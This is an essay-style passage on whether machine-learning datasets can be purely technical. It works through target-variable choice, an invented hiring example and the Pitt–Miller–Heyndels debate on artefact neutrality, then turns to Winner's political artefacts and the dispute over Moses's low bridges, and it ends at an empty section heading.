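# Whether machine-learning datasets can be treated as purely technical

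## What a machine-learning dataset is, and what calling it technical or political means

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that people assemble so that a computer program can find patterns in it. The examples may be photographs, recordings, web pages, medical records or rows in a spreadsheet. An algorithm uses them to adjust the numbers in a very large formula until the formula's outputs match the right answers. The finished formula, called a model, can then make predictions about new cases. Faults in a dataset tend to reappear in models trained on it.

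Engineers design datasets for a purpose, test them and repair them, much as they do software. People disagree about whether that makes datasets purely technical. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google called "purely technical" engineering a myth in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), and argued that datasets are inseparable from politics. Others think that claim is false, or too vague to be useful. The answer depends a good deal on which step of building a dataset is being discussed.

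### How people build a dataset

The simplest dataset to picture is a table. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) calls each row an instance (one patient, one photograph) and each column a feature. One column often holds the label, which is the answer the model must learn to predict, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph of a pet.

Before there is a table, somebody has to choose a task. They have to turn a goal, often a vague one, into something specific that a computer can predict, which practitioners call the target variable. Sometimes this is easy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes that people roughly agree on which emails are spam, but not on who is a good employee. Even predicting loan defaults requires a decision, because lenders have to settle how many months of missed payments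 count, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose targets. The data scientists started from whatever data they had, tried out a target, and swapped it for another if the first proved too hard to predict. Of their five criteria for a target, only validity was about whether it captured what they cared about. They also wanted it to be simple, predictable, cheap and easy to carry over to other settings.

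The next step is collecting the data, and much can depend on who is at hand. TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences from the late 1980s, became one of the first benchmarks for speech recognition. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report in the textbook chapter *Datasets* that its 630 speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments, that 70% were men, and that the documentation lists 578 as White. Collecting data from the web involves more parties. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes their roles for CommonPool, a large public dataset. The nonprofit Common Crawl archives web pages, a curator selects and formats material from them, an annotator adds information, and a distributor hosts the dataset for others to download. CommonPool's curators did the annotating themselves, using face-detection software to mark which pictures contained faces.

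Raw material is full of duplicates and junk, so the makers filter it, using a rule or a model to choose what stays. Some filters only remove broken files, but others change which people the dataset covers. For example, TIMIT's makers recorded a few speakers with foreign accents and left them off the published disc.

The makers also need categories to sort the material into, and they often borrow them. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English nouns. The version used for an annual research competition had 1,000 categories, of which 118 were breeds of dog and three were kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Dog breeds suited researchers at the time, who wanted a hard test with many similar classes.

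Then someone attaches the labels. For ImageNet, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries did this through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, by deciding whether each candidate picture matched its supposed category. Automated systems now do some of this work. Either way, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a written scheme sets out the permitted labels, the instructions and the procedure for settling disagreements. Many datasets about people have no annotator because the label already exists in records as an arrest, a diagnosis or a sales figure.

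The makers then split the examples into training data and test data, to score the model on cases it has not seen. How they divide the examples affects what the score means. The US standards institute NIST once took its training examples of handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees and its test examples from high-school students. The researchers who turned this material into the MNIST benchmark mixed the two groups, so that a score would reflect how well a program learned digits rather than how well it coped with a change of writers. But Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that if the same faulty process labelled both the training and test data, the model can score well by reproducing the fault.

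Once a dataset is released, on a public platform or inside a company, people reuse it for purposes its makers never considered. A botanist measured irises to study plant species. Tens of thousands of researchers have since used the resulting table of 150 flowers, and most only wanted to try out an algorithm on real data.

People no longer need to carry out these steps. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*, describe a system in which AI models found public sources, proposed prediction tasks, wrote the construction code and reviewed the results, while ordinary software handled publication. In 81.5 hours it released fourteen datasets at about $2.74 each. The task in one dataset was to predict whether firms that had won a first research grant would receive a second-phase grant. The published description stated that no information about outcomes had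 determined which firms were included. But the code dropped some firms because of ambiguous entries in their later award records, and the automated reviewer approved it. A separate review found this ordinary engineering fault by comparing the code with the description, which did not require weighing one person's interests against another's.

### Two correct tables that favour different people

In an invented example, a firm has records of 1,000 past hires, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and wants a model that picks out good applicants. It has to decide which past hires were good. It could count everyone who stayed a year, or everyone who met the sales target.

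| Meaning of "good hire" | Group A (600 people) | Group B (400 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed a year | 300 (50%) | 160 (40%) |
| Met the sales target | 240 (40%) | 180 (45%) |

Even if the records of who stayed and the sales figures contain no errors, switching from the first definition of "good" to the second takes that label away from at least 60 people in A and gives it to at least 20 in B.

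Suppose 200 people now apply, 100 from each group, who resemble the past hires. A model that perfectly predicted staying would approve 50 applicants from A and 40 from B, while one that perfectly predicted sales would approve 40 from A and 45 from B. Real models are imperfect, but if their scores are well calibrated, the average score in each group will follow the same rates, so a model trained on the staying table will favour A and one trained on the sales table will favour B. Deleting the column that records the group may not prevent this, because other columns can stand in for it. In testimony to the US employment discrimination agency, Barocas and Selbst (2015) described how the company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. Evolv knew that where people live can track race, and it left distance out.

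We cannot choose between the two tables by accuracy, because each model can be perfectly accurate about its own label. We might be able to choose by the firm's purpose: if losing staff costs the firm more than missed sales do, staying is the better label for the firm, and an engineer could calculate that. This is a reasonable argument, but it takes the firm's interest as the standard, and the applicants, who also have something at stake, had no part in that decision. The firm's interest also won't always settle the choice. Passi and Barocas note that an employer can sometimes find another target that serves the business at least as well and leaves a smaller gap between groups.

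*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) produces an effect similar to the one in the invented case, using real data. It groups real people's results on eleven cognitive tests into five traits, such as memory and attention. A user decides how much each trait matters in a good employee, then chooses a second set of weights. The software labels a sample of the top scorers as "good" under each definition and trains a model on each set of labels. The two models often select markedly different proportions of men and women, for instance. Because users make up the weights, the simulator shows that the effect can occur with real scores, but not how often employers' actual definitions produce it.

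A consequential choice of label does not always involve a conflict of interests, because sometimes one label is simply worse. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. Of those whose haemoglobin was in the range for anaemia, 62% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. Such a record existed for 57% of the non-white participants in that range, but only 36% of the white ones. The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test for anaemia, diabetes and kidney disease. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood tests, and they picked different people. A single blood result is not a diagnosis, but it is the better guide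 for finding untreated illness, and both patients and doctors have reason to want it.

A well-known American case lies somewhere between. Health systems used software to choose patients for extra care, and the software predicted future spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs than equally sick white patients, which made them less likely to be chosen. If the aim was to find the sickest patients, spending was a poor measure, and a technical argument is enough to reject it. That argument would not apply if an insurer only wanted to forecast its bills.

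### What counts as political

People who call datasets political are using the word more broadly than in everyday speech, where it usually refers to parties, candidates and elections. Hardly any dataset is political in that everyday sense. The broader meaning varies from one person to another.

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", along with what people do within them. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, sets party and electoral matters aside and uses the political scientist Harold Lasswell's definition of politics as "who gets what, when, how". The "what" can be money, status, respect, rights and much else.

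By Lasswell's definition, the choice of label in the hiring case is political because it moves jobs from one group to the other. Winner's definition concerns who decides. Suppose branch managers used to choose their own staff and now must accept the model's ranking, which head office controls. Even if the same people got the jobs, authority would have moved from the branch managers to head office.

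Lasswell's phrase covers nearly everything, since even a new variety of wheat or a timetable affects who gets what. If any effect on the distribution of goods is enough to make something political, "datasets are political" is true but barely informative. The claim has more content if "purely technical" means that people can make and judge a thing by standards of function and accuracy alone, without choosing between anyone's competing interests. The grant dataset's faulty filter fits that description, but the choice between staying and sales does not, unless the firm's interest is the only one that counts.

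### What "purely technical" can deny

Someone who says a dataset is purely technical could be denying any of three claims: that the dataset itself has political properties, that making it involves political choices, and that anyone who evaluates it must consider power, rights or fairness as well as accuracy.

People often argue for one of these claims and think they have established another, but one can be true while another is false. The firm's analyst may have made a political choice when she picked staying rather than sales, yet someone could grant this and still insist that her spreadsheet is a list of true facts with no politics in it. Similarly, a weather service may gather rainfall records without any apparent conflict of interests, and an insurer may use them decades later to withdraw cover from poor districts. It isn't obvious that a political complaint about the insurer should count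 against the records.

The work behind the iris table was political, in an ugly way, but the table can apparently be judged on technical grounds alone for some uses. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who published it in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936, was a eugenicist and had eugenic applications in mind for the methods he was developing. Yet a student who wants to know whether an algorithm can tell three species of iris apart has no evident reason to check anything except whether the measurements are right.

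The question, then, is whether people can make and judge machine-learning datasets by function and accuracy alone, and if they can do so only for some datasets, which ones. Four views compete to answer it:

- Artefacts are neutral: a dataset contains no values, and only people and what they do with it are open to political judgement.
- A design can settle a political question: the way someone arranges a thing can fix who holds power or gets access, before anyone uses it.
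- An artefact is political through its role in a social system: what matters is how a dataset works together with the people, rules and organisations around it, which is the position of Hutchinson and colleagues.
- Many datasets are technical instruments: whatever is true of hiring records, people can build and judge a benchmark for comparing algorithms by how well it measures.

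## The view that artefacts are neutral and only people have politics

Outside philosophy, many people who make technology assume that it is neutral. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Fry's example was GPS, which people invented to launch nuclear missiles and now use to deliver pizzas. On this view, if an employer uses a table of past hires to treat applicants unfairly, we should blame the employer, not the table.

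Most philosophers of technology reject this view, and few have defended it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 essay takes its title from the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". Costa and Andrade, who criticised the view in 2024, call his defence the best.

### Pitt's case

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or a group, and adds that this endorsement motivates what they do. Someone who values safety, for instance, prefers a world with fewer accidents and will pay for a stronger railing, but the railing itself has no preferences. If a racist architect designs a bridge to keep Black people out, Pitt would say that we have learned something about the architect rather than the bridge.

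He then challenges his opponents to show him the value. His target is the story, which historians dispute, that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses and the Black passengers who relied on them. We could point to the height on a blueprint of such a bridge, but that is only one number among many, including the depth of the roadbed. Pitt asks why the height should be Moses's value when the depth isn't. Visiting the bridge wouldn't help, because we would see only brick, stone and pavement, and a value has no colour or weight.

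This is a problem for the claim that the firm's table of past hires is political. In that invented example, the label column might hold a one for each person who stayed a year and a zero for everyone else. Reading all 1,000 cells would not reveal a preference for loyal staff over good salespeople.

People also disagree about what an object stands for. Some say Virginia Tech's football stadium embodies values, and Pitt asks whose they are. The university's president may see prestige in it, a player may see a step towards a professional career, and a student may see everything that is good about the place. Pitt doesn't think an artefact's effects settle whose values it embodies either, since they can go against what its builder wanted. Moses's low bridges might have led manufacturers to sell lower, cheaper buses, which would have taken Black passengers to the beach.

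Pitt does allow one sense in which technology involves values, but he thinks it is trivial. He takes it from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without deciding which mistakes they are willing to risk. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), illustrates this with a cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings. Engineers who care most about safety will demand more proof that the method works than engineers who care most about cost, and the finished ceiling will reflect their decision. For Pitt, the same is true of everything people do after weighing risks, so calling technology value-laden only means that human decisions involve values.

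Miller turns all of this into a short argument:

1. If artefacts contain values in any sense that isn't trivial, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the supposedly trivial sense matters. Miller tries all of these.

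### Whether we have to be able to find the value

Miller objects that Pitt confuses whether a technology embodies a value with whether anyone can recognise that value in it. Some city benches have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. Most passers-by probably don't notice this purpose, and Miller thinks values in technology are so effective partly because people rarely notice them. He also describes a blind woman who loves archery and collects memorabilia of great archers. An archer may embody the excellence she values even though she can't recognise it in him.

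Heyndels also rejects Pitt's conclusion, but doesn't think these examples damage the premise. Pitt requires that people be able to identify a value, and they may be able to even if most never have. Someone who can't program couldn't tell from Twitter's code whether the site boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer could. Likewise, anyone who wonders why the bench has bars can find out. To refute the premise, Miller would need an artefact with a value that nobody could identify, and he doesn't give one.

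Heyndels seems right about this, and the point also applies to datasets. An applicant has no way of knowing that the staying label favours group A, but an analyst who has both possible labels and the size of each group can work it out in minutes.

Miller's objection to Pitt's definition of a value is stronger. If a value is somebody's endorsement, then it is true by definition that no bridge or table could have one. Heyndels agrees that this begs the question and adds that the definition confuses values, such as fairness and loyalty, with the act of endorsing them. Miller also doubts that values have to motivate anyone, because a person can value the beauty of mathematics without ever wanting to do any.

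Miller instead defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, by how much people want them or by how things ought to be. He prefers this definition because it doesn't decide in advance whether a physical object can have a value. For datasets, though, it may favour the answer that they can. A column that marks some people as "good" so that software can rank applicants is almost by description a basis for ranking, and Pitt could fairly object that the definition now rules out his view.

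Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, think Pitt takes the idea of a value being "in" something too literally. Hardly anyone else reads it that way. On the more usual reading, an artefact is value-laden if its design gives us good reason to expect that using it will produce results in line with some value. The hiring table looks less neutral on this reading, because we can predict from it which group a model trained on it will favour before the firm has scored any applicants.

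Swoboda and Lauwaert also argue that Pitt's reasoning doesn't apply to AI systems because, unlike bridges, they make decisions, and deciding means ranking options. This argument doesn't help much with datasets, because a dataset doesn't make decisions, although a model trained on it might.

### Miller's principle and the "good hire" column

Miller also argues that we can find values in artefacts. Sometimes they are in the design documents. The designers of a computer game for teaching girls to program, for example, listed autonomy and gender equity as their guiding values. In other cases we can see the values in the object itself, as with the concern for safety in a road sign that warns of danger. Heyndels thinks Pitt has an easy reply to the road sign example. Pitt can agree that the sign needs paint and metal to convey its message, and still say that the paint and metal are neutral with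 respect to that message.

Miller's answer to the stadium example is more convincing. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share the belief that it is, but it remains one even if someone doubts it. In the same way, a cross in a church can have a religious meaning even if a visitor misunderstands it. Physical features also limit the possible interpretations. A university that didn't care about football would not have built such a large stadium, and people could not interpret a dozen dingy bleachers however they liked.

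He then offers the general principle that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The furnaces in Nazi death camps seem to be as clear a case as any. Miller, drawing on an analysis by Katz, notes that they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep different people's ashes apart, since no families would be burying them.

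The firm's label column marks a past hire as "good" if the person stayed a year. Its function is to show a learning algorithm which past hires the firm would like more of. This function is value-laden in Miller's sense, because it ranks people by how much the firm wants them.

The column needs physical features too. Miller points out that data needs a physical medium, such as a magnetic disk. For the algorithm to learn who stays, the disk must hold a pattern that separates the 460 people who stayed from the 540 who left. So the column meets this condition if we describe its function as picking out people who will stay. But if we describe its function as picking out good employees, the column doesn't need that pattern, because one marking the 420 people who met the sales target could serve that function instead.

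It is much harder to say whether anything else justifies the pattern. The firm could say that payroll already had the records, that it is easy to predict who will stay, or that replacing staff is expensive. These are ordinary reasons, much like those data scientists gave Guerdan and colleagues.

Whether such a reason is a defence of the column depends on which value we think the column embodies. If someone says it embodies a preference for loyal staff, the expense of replacing people explains why the firm has that preference. It isn't a separate justification for the column, so the column may well pass the test. But if someone says the column embodies a preference for group A, whose members stayed more often, the expense of replacing people is a good alternative explanation, and the principle gives us no grounds for saying that the column embodies that preference.

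This verdict would change if the firm had counted only people who stayed thirteen months, and had added the extra month only because many people in group B had twelve-month contracts. Nothing else would then justify the cut-off, so by Miller's principle the column would embody a preference for group A.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable. The firm may think that already having the payroll data is reason enough to use a label that will affect who gets hired. A rejected applicant may disagree. Settling this means deciding how much the applicant's interests count against the firm's convenience, which was the original dispute.

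The column fails the test but may still not be neutral, because Miller says in a note that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary. He adds that two of his own examples don't meet them: an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and colour film whose pigments captured light skin well and dark skin badly. Both results could have come about without anyone wanting them, although Miller thinks both may reveal a tacit judgement about which customers mattered. Complaints about datasets often concern similar cases, in which someone makes a choice for ordinary reasons and unintentionally harms other people. Miller's principle doesn't settle these cases, where a test would be most useful.

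### What a data file is without its codebook

Heyndels thinks Pitt makes his mistake at the start, when he asks us to look at "the actual physical thing". We can use physics to describe a car's mass and shape, but to say that the car has broken down, we also need to know what cars are for. An artefact is a physical object that people made to do something, so a description that leaves out its function is incomplete.

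People find out the functions of things by ordinary research. Historians use records to work out what a designer intended. Sociologists study what an object does for a group, such as how a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, even if its members have never thought about it. Heyndels argues that if a function is morally good or bad, finding the function also means finding a value. Dutch sea dykes exist to protect people from floods, so we can identify safety as their value without looking for it in the stones.

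It isn't obvious whether this argument is stronger or weaker for a data file. Suppose the firm's label column is headed "V7" and holds only ones and zeros. To know what they mean, we need the codebook, which explains what each column records and what each code stands for.

In one respect the argument is much stronger for datasets than for bridges. We can't learn a bridge's purpose from a physical description, but we can work out whether a bus will fit underneath. We can learn almost nothing about past hires from a physical description of the disk. If we search the disk for values in the way Pitt suggests, we won't find any, but we won't find any employees or sales either. By that standard the file couldn't be accurate, because ones and zeros are accurate or inaccurate only if they are about something. Someone who calls a dataset purely technical still wants to say that it can be accurate.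 Since they need the codebook to check its accuracy, they can't consistently ignore the codebook when the question is about values.

The codebook helps Pitt in another respect. If we rewrote it so that a one in V7 meant "had a parking permit", the supposed preference for loyal staff would disappear, although nothing on the disk would have changed. A low bridge, by contrast, stops a tall bus whatever anyone believes about it. If a value can come and go with a document that people wrote, it may only ever have been in the people.

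But the learning algorithm can run without the codebook. Once somebody sets V7 as the column to predict, the algorithm will fit the ones and zeros in the same way whether they stand for loyalty or for parking. If the firm loses the codebook, and a new analyst guesses that V7 means "good employee" and trains a model on it, the new model will still favour group A. The column can therefore affect applicants even when nobody has the codebook needed to understand and criticise it. Unlike the bridge, though, a table does nothing to anyone until somebody trains a model on it and acts on the results.

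The neutrality thesis is most plausible for the bare file, which isn't what people usually mean by a dataset. The codebook explains much of what the columns are for, so Heyndels's argument applies once we count it as part of the dataset.

It applies less well to harms that nobody intended. Heyndels counts an artefact's contribution to a larger system as one of its functions, even if no one planned it, and says that artefacts contributing to social inequality go against the value of fairness. But Heyndels admits that this kind of function is extremely inclusive. Even a water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the global economy. In the hiring example, either label puts one of the groups at a disadvantage. We need a view about fairness before we can say which label has the harmful function, and we can't get that view by studying the columns, so Pitt has a point here, at least.

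### Effects without values

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artefacts last. In 2015, a thirty-year-old Commodore Amiga still controlled the air conditioning at nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. A new system would have cost $1.5–2 million, and the schools still occasionally called back the person who had programmed the old one as a high-school student. Miller argues that the values of people who build things can outlast them in the same way, even after society has changed its mind. Datasets last for a slightly different reason. Although a column is quick to edit, the makers of a public dataset can't change everyone else's copy.

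This is a good reason to care about the decisions that go into artefacts, but it doesn't obviously show that the values are in the artefacts, because a lasting effect need not contain the attitudes that caused it.

Recent defenders of neutrality rely on this difference between having an effect and having a value. Pitt's later chapter "Value-free Technology?" appeared in Robson and Tsou's 2023 anthology *Technology Ethics*, along with a chapter by David Morrow that takes the other side. Morrow argues that people respond to incentives, and that technologies change incentives by making some things easier and others harder. Social media platforms, for example, encourage addictive use. The results can be good or bad whatever the users intended, and Morrow concludes that technology isn't neutral. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, side with Pitt and reply that showing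 how technologies affect behaviour doesn't prove that they have values of their own.

Something can change what people do without having values, and this is probably the best argument a defender of neutrality has. Snow makes driving harder and skiing easier, and it changes people's behaviour in ways they didn't plan, but nobody thinks snow has values. Morrow takes the neutrality thesis to be that the results of a technology depend on its users' decisions and intentions. Pitt's thesis is about what artefacts contain, so he can accept everything Morrow says about incentives. The snow argument works less well against Heyndels, though, because the hiring table, unlike snow, was made for a purpose.

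*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) describes Peterson and Spahn's weaker neutrality thesis, which allows for such effects. A terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase kills ten million people if it contains an atomic bomb and nobody if it is empty. The bomb affects how we judge the terrorist's act, but we don't have to say that the bomb has values. Similarly, an analyst who presses "train" will help different applicants depending on which label is in the file, and we may judge the act differently.

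Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi also like Pitt's view because it keeps responsibility with people, including the users and institutions that choose, deploy and regulate a technology. They worry that Morrow puts too much of the blame on designers. Pitt himself said in 2014 that machines don't make you do anything and that you can't blame them for what you do. Miller replies that the view can also help people avoid responsibility, as when arms dealers say that they only supply neutral tools. These arguments don't settle whether artefacts contain values, because a belief can encourage people to take responsibility and still be false.

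Pitt also understates how much an artefact's design can determine before anyone chooses how to use it. Allchin (2000), in *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of "Thinking about"*, gives the example of a gun with a two-part trigger that requires an adult-sized hand. People still do the killing, but the trigger makes it harder for a child to fire the gun.

Pitt doesn't think engineers can forget about ethics. When critics of an earlier book accused him of ruling ethics and politics out of the philosophy of technology, he answered in *The Author Replies* that he had only moved them, since we should first get the facts as straight as we can and then argue about values. He added that many apparent disputes about the facts are really about how people created or found them.

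That order is hard to follow when the facts are labels. There is no fact about which of the 1,000 people were good hires until somebody decides whether "good" means staying or selling, and that decision already favours one of the groups.

Pitt's view also gives less support than one might expect to the idea that engineering is purely technical. He insists that human decisions, including those of engineers, always involve values. Anyone who accepts his whole argument should say that the analyst's choice of labels involved values, even though the firm's table is neutral.

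## The view that a design can settle a political question

Pitt looked for a value in the bridge and found only a number on a blueprint. Winner's essay, first published in 1980, is about how a design affects arrangements of power and authority. A bridge can affect them by keeping people away from a beach, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the bridge contains a value.

Winner wanted to study machines as well as the social and economic systems around them. He was answering social scientists who held that only those systems matter. He thought their view was a useful correction to the idea that inventions develop by their own logic and then reshape society, but taken literally, it implies that once we know who held power, there is nothing more to learn from the machine. He thought a machine could be political in either of two ways. Sometimes people can design a device in different ways,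 and the one they choose settles an issue in their community. In other cases, any workable version of the technology seems to bring a particular form of authority with it.

### Designs that settle an issue

The best-known example is Moses's low bridges. Moses planned many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, some only nine feet above the kerb, which was too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, claims that this was deliberate. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, while poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, could not get there by bus. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway to the beach.

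A second story concerns Cyrus McCormick II, who owned a reaping-machine factory in Chicago and was fighting the iron moulders' union in the mid-1880s. He spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines, a new and largely untested invention that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. By then he had used them to destroy the union, as he had intended.

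In both stories, someone chose a design to get a result that had little to do with its official purpose of carrying cars or casting iron. Winner thinks we miss such results if we only ask whether people use a tool well or badly.

A design can settle a political question even if nobody intends it to. Until disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, the design of buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing kept many of them out of public life. Winner attributes this to long neglect rather than malice.

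His most detailed example of this sort is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass, whereas pickers had to go through the field three or four times. Because it handles the fruit roughly, researchers bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

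William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner instead blames the concentration on decades of agricultural research at public universities that tended to favour large agricultural businesses.

Lawyers for a group that included farm workers sued the university for spending tax money on projects that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this charge would mean giving up all research with any practical use. Winner points out that people choose a machine's features as well as whether to build it. When engineers later added electronic sorters to the harvester, for example, they changed its effects on wealth and power in California farming. The university's worry is reasonable if the only choice is whether to build the machine, but a university can also ask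 whom a feature will help without giving up on harvesters.

Winner compares these decisions to passing laws. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the decision hard to reverse.

### Technologies that bring authority with them

Some technologies may work only if the people running them accept authority. In 1872 Friedrich Engels told anarchists that authority would survive even a successful revolution. He argued that the jobs in a cotton mill depend on one another and on the steam engine, so the workers must keep fixed hours and follow directions, whoever owns the mill. He thought the same was true of railways and ships at sea.

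Winner separates a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, a technology requires certain social relations as a practical matter, though not a logical one. Sailors could vote on every turn of the wheel, for example, but they would probably lose the ship. In the weak form, a technology is strongly compatible with certain relations but could exist without them.

Winner's clearest example of the strong form is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a rigid, centralised chain of command. Railways are harder to classify. The business historian Alfred Chandler showed that running trains safely and regularly over long distances took a large hierarchy of managers, and that the traditional family firm usually couldn't do it. Winner accepts that big systems work well under central management but leaves open whether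 they need it, since people also cite Swedish car-assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that they don't.

Advocates of solar power made only the weak claim. They said solar equipment can be spread over many sites, so local communities can understand and control it more easily. Winner doubted that these benefits would follow automatically, because they depend on which equipment people build and which institutions they set up to run it.

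He also distinguishes conditions internal to a technical system from external ones. Engels's claim was internal, because it concerned how people inside the mill must organise themselves. Engels treated the effect on the rest of society as a separate question. The solar advocates' claim was external, because it concerned the kind of society that solar power suits. A democracy can put its bombs under authoritarian command and remain a democracy if it stops authoritarian habits from spreading.

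Winner feared that the controls a technology requires often spread to the rest of society. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, terrorists might steal some. Governments would then have a strong case for background checks and wiretapping, which could target ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers.

### The dispute over Moses's bridges

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the bridge story to two interviews in Caro's book. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and could have known at first hand what he wanted, described an instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who could not have known this at first hand, noticed the low bridges decades later, measured one with a yardstick, and drew his own conclusion.

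The bridges' height also has innocent explanations. Planners thought of parkways as long parks for pleasure driving, and Joerges found that they kept buses and lorries off nearly all of them. The one exception he mentions is the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. American engineers told him that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal, to accommodate traffic that wasn't allowed there. People without cars could also reach Long Island's beaches by the railway, which had served the island since 1877, or by the many ordinary roads.

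The ban on buses weakens the story but doesn't refute it. Officials can easily lift a ban, but they would have to rebuild a low bridge to let buses under it. If Moses wanted to keep buses out permanently, low bridges would have been useful even with the ban in place. But the ban also gives an ordinary reason not to build higher bridges, so their height alone can't establish his motive.

In the same issue of the journal, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable as evidence against the story. According to Berry, a media scholar who described their article on a historians' mailing list in 2015, they had considered publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". It would have been a poor refutation, because buses that ran in the 1990s don't show what could pass under the bridges when Moses built them. A historian on the same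 list suggested that buses had become lower since then.

Woolgar and Cooper didn't think they had settled the matter either. According to Joerges's reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), they called the story of Moses's bridges a kind of urban legend, which nobody could ever conclusively prove or debunk. This seems too pessimistic, because people can measure the bridges even though we may never know what Moses was thinking.

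In 2017, Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that the clearances on the Southern State were usually at least a foot lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and reports that four bridges were under eight feet.

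These figures are good evidence that Moses built lower than other planners did, and a general ban on buses doesn't explain that difference. They fit Shapiro's account, though they don't establish the motive. It isn't clear that the one-foot difference mattered much, because a bridge a foot higher than the Southern State average would still have been two feet too low for one of Winner's twelve-foot buses. Ordinary parkway bridges may therefore have stopped them as well.

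Moses also had simpler methods than the bridges. Caro's book, which NYC Urbanism quotes, reports that buses needed permits to enter state parks and that Black groups found these permits very hard to get. Moses probably did want the bridges to keep buses out, but the evidence for a racist motive depends heavily on Shapiro's memory, and the bridges were at most one of several things that kept Black visitors away.

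### What remains if the story is false

Without the bridges, Winner loses his best example of a person building a prejudice into something that outlasts him. McCormick's machines can't replace it, because he got rid of them after three years. Winner also loses an unusually simple mechanism, since a tall bus won't fit under a low bridge. It takes some economics to explain how a harvester puts a small farm out of business.

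But he still claims that a design can favour some people over others, since the harvester example never depended on anyone's motives. Joerges concedes in a footnote that Winner thought many of the most important cases didn't fit the categories of intended and unintended.

Joerges says in his reply that Moses's intentions weren't his main concern, and that Winner's claim is doubtful for any technical artefact. He thinks the power people attribute to a building comes from rules about who may use it, and that its physical form rarely constrains anyone except in trivial ways. The inaccessible buildings are a good counterexample, because a person in a wheelchair may have every right to enter a library and still be unable to climb its steps.

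The harvester is a better example for Joerges's argument. A price of $50,000 shuts out small growers only if each of them has to buy a machine. If they had shared machines, more of them might have stayed in business with the same design, although the pickers would still have lost their work. Winner also doesn't estimate how many growers would have left the industry without the harvester, so we can't attribute the whole fall from 4,000 growers to 600 to the machine.

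The harvester therefore supports a more modest claim than the bridges seemed to. Given how people owned farms and sold tomatoes in California, the design favoured large growers, and a study of costs per ton would not have revealed that. Even this claim is a problem for the view that engineers can judge a design by its efficiency alone.

### Dataset choices that resemble the harvester

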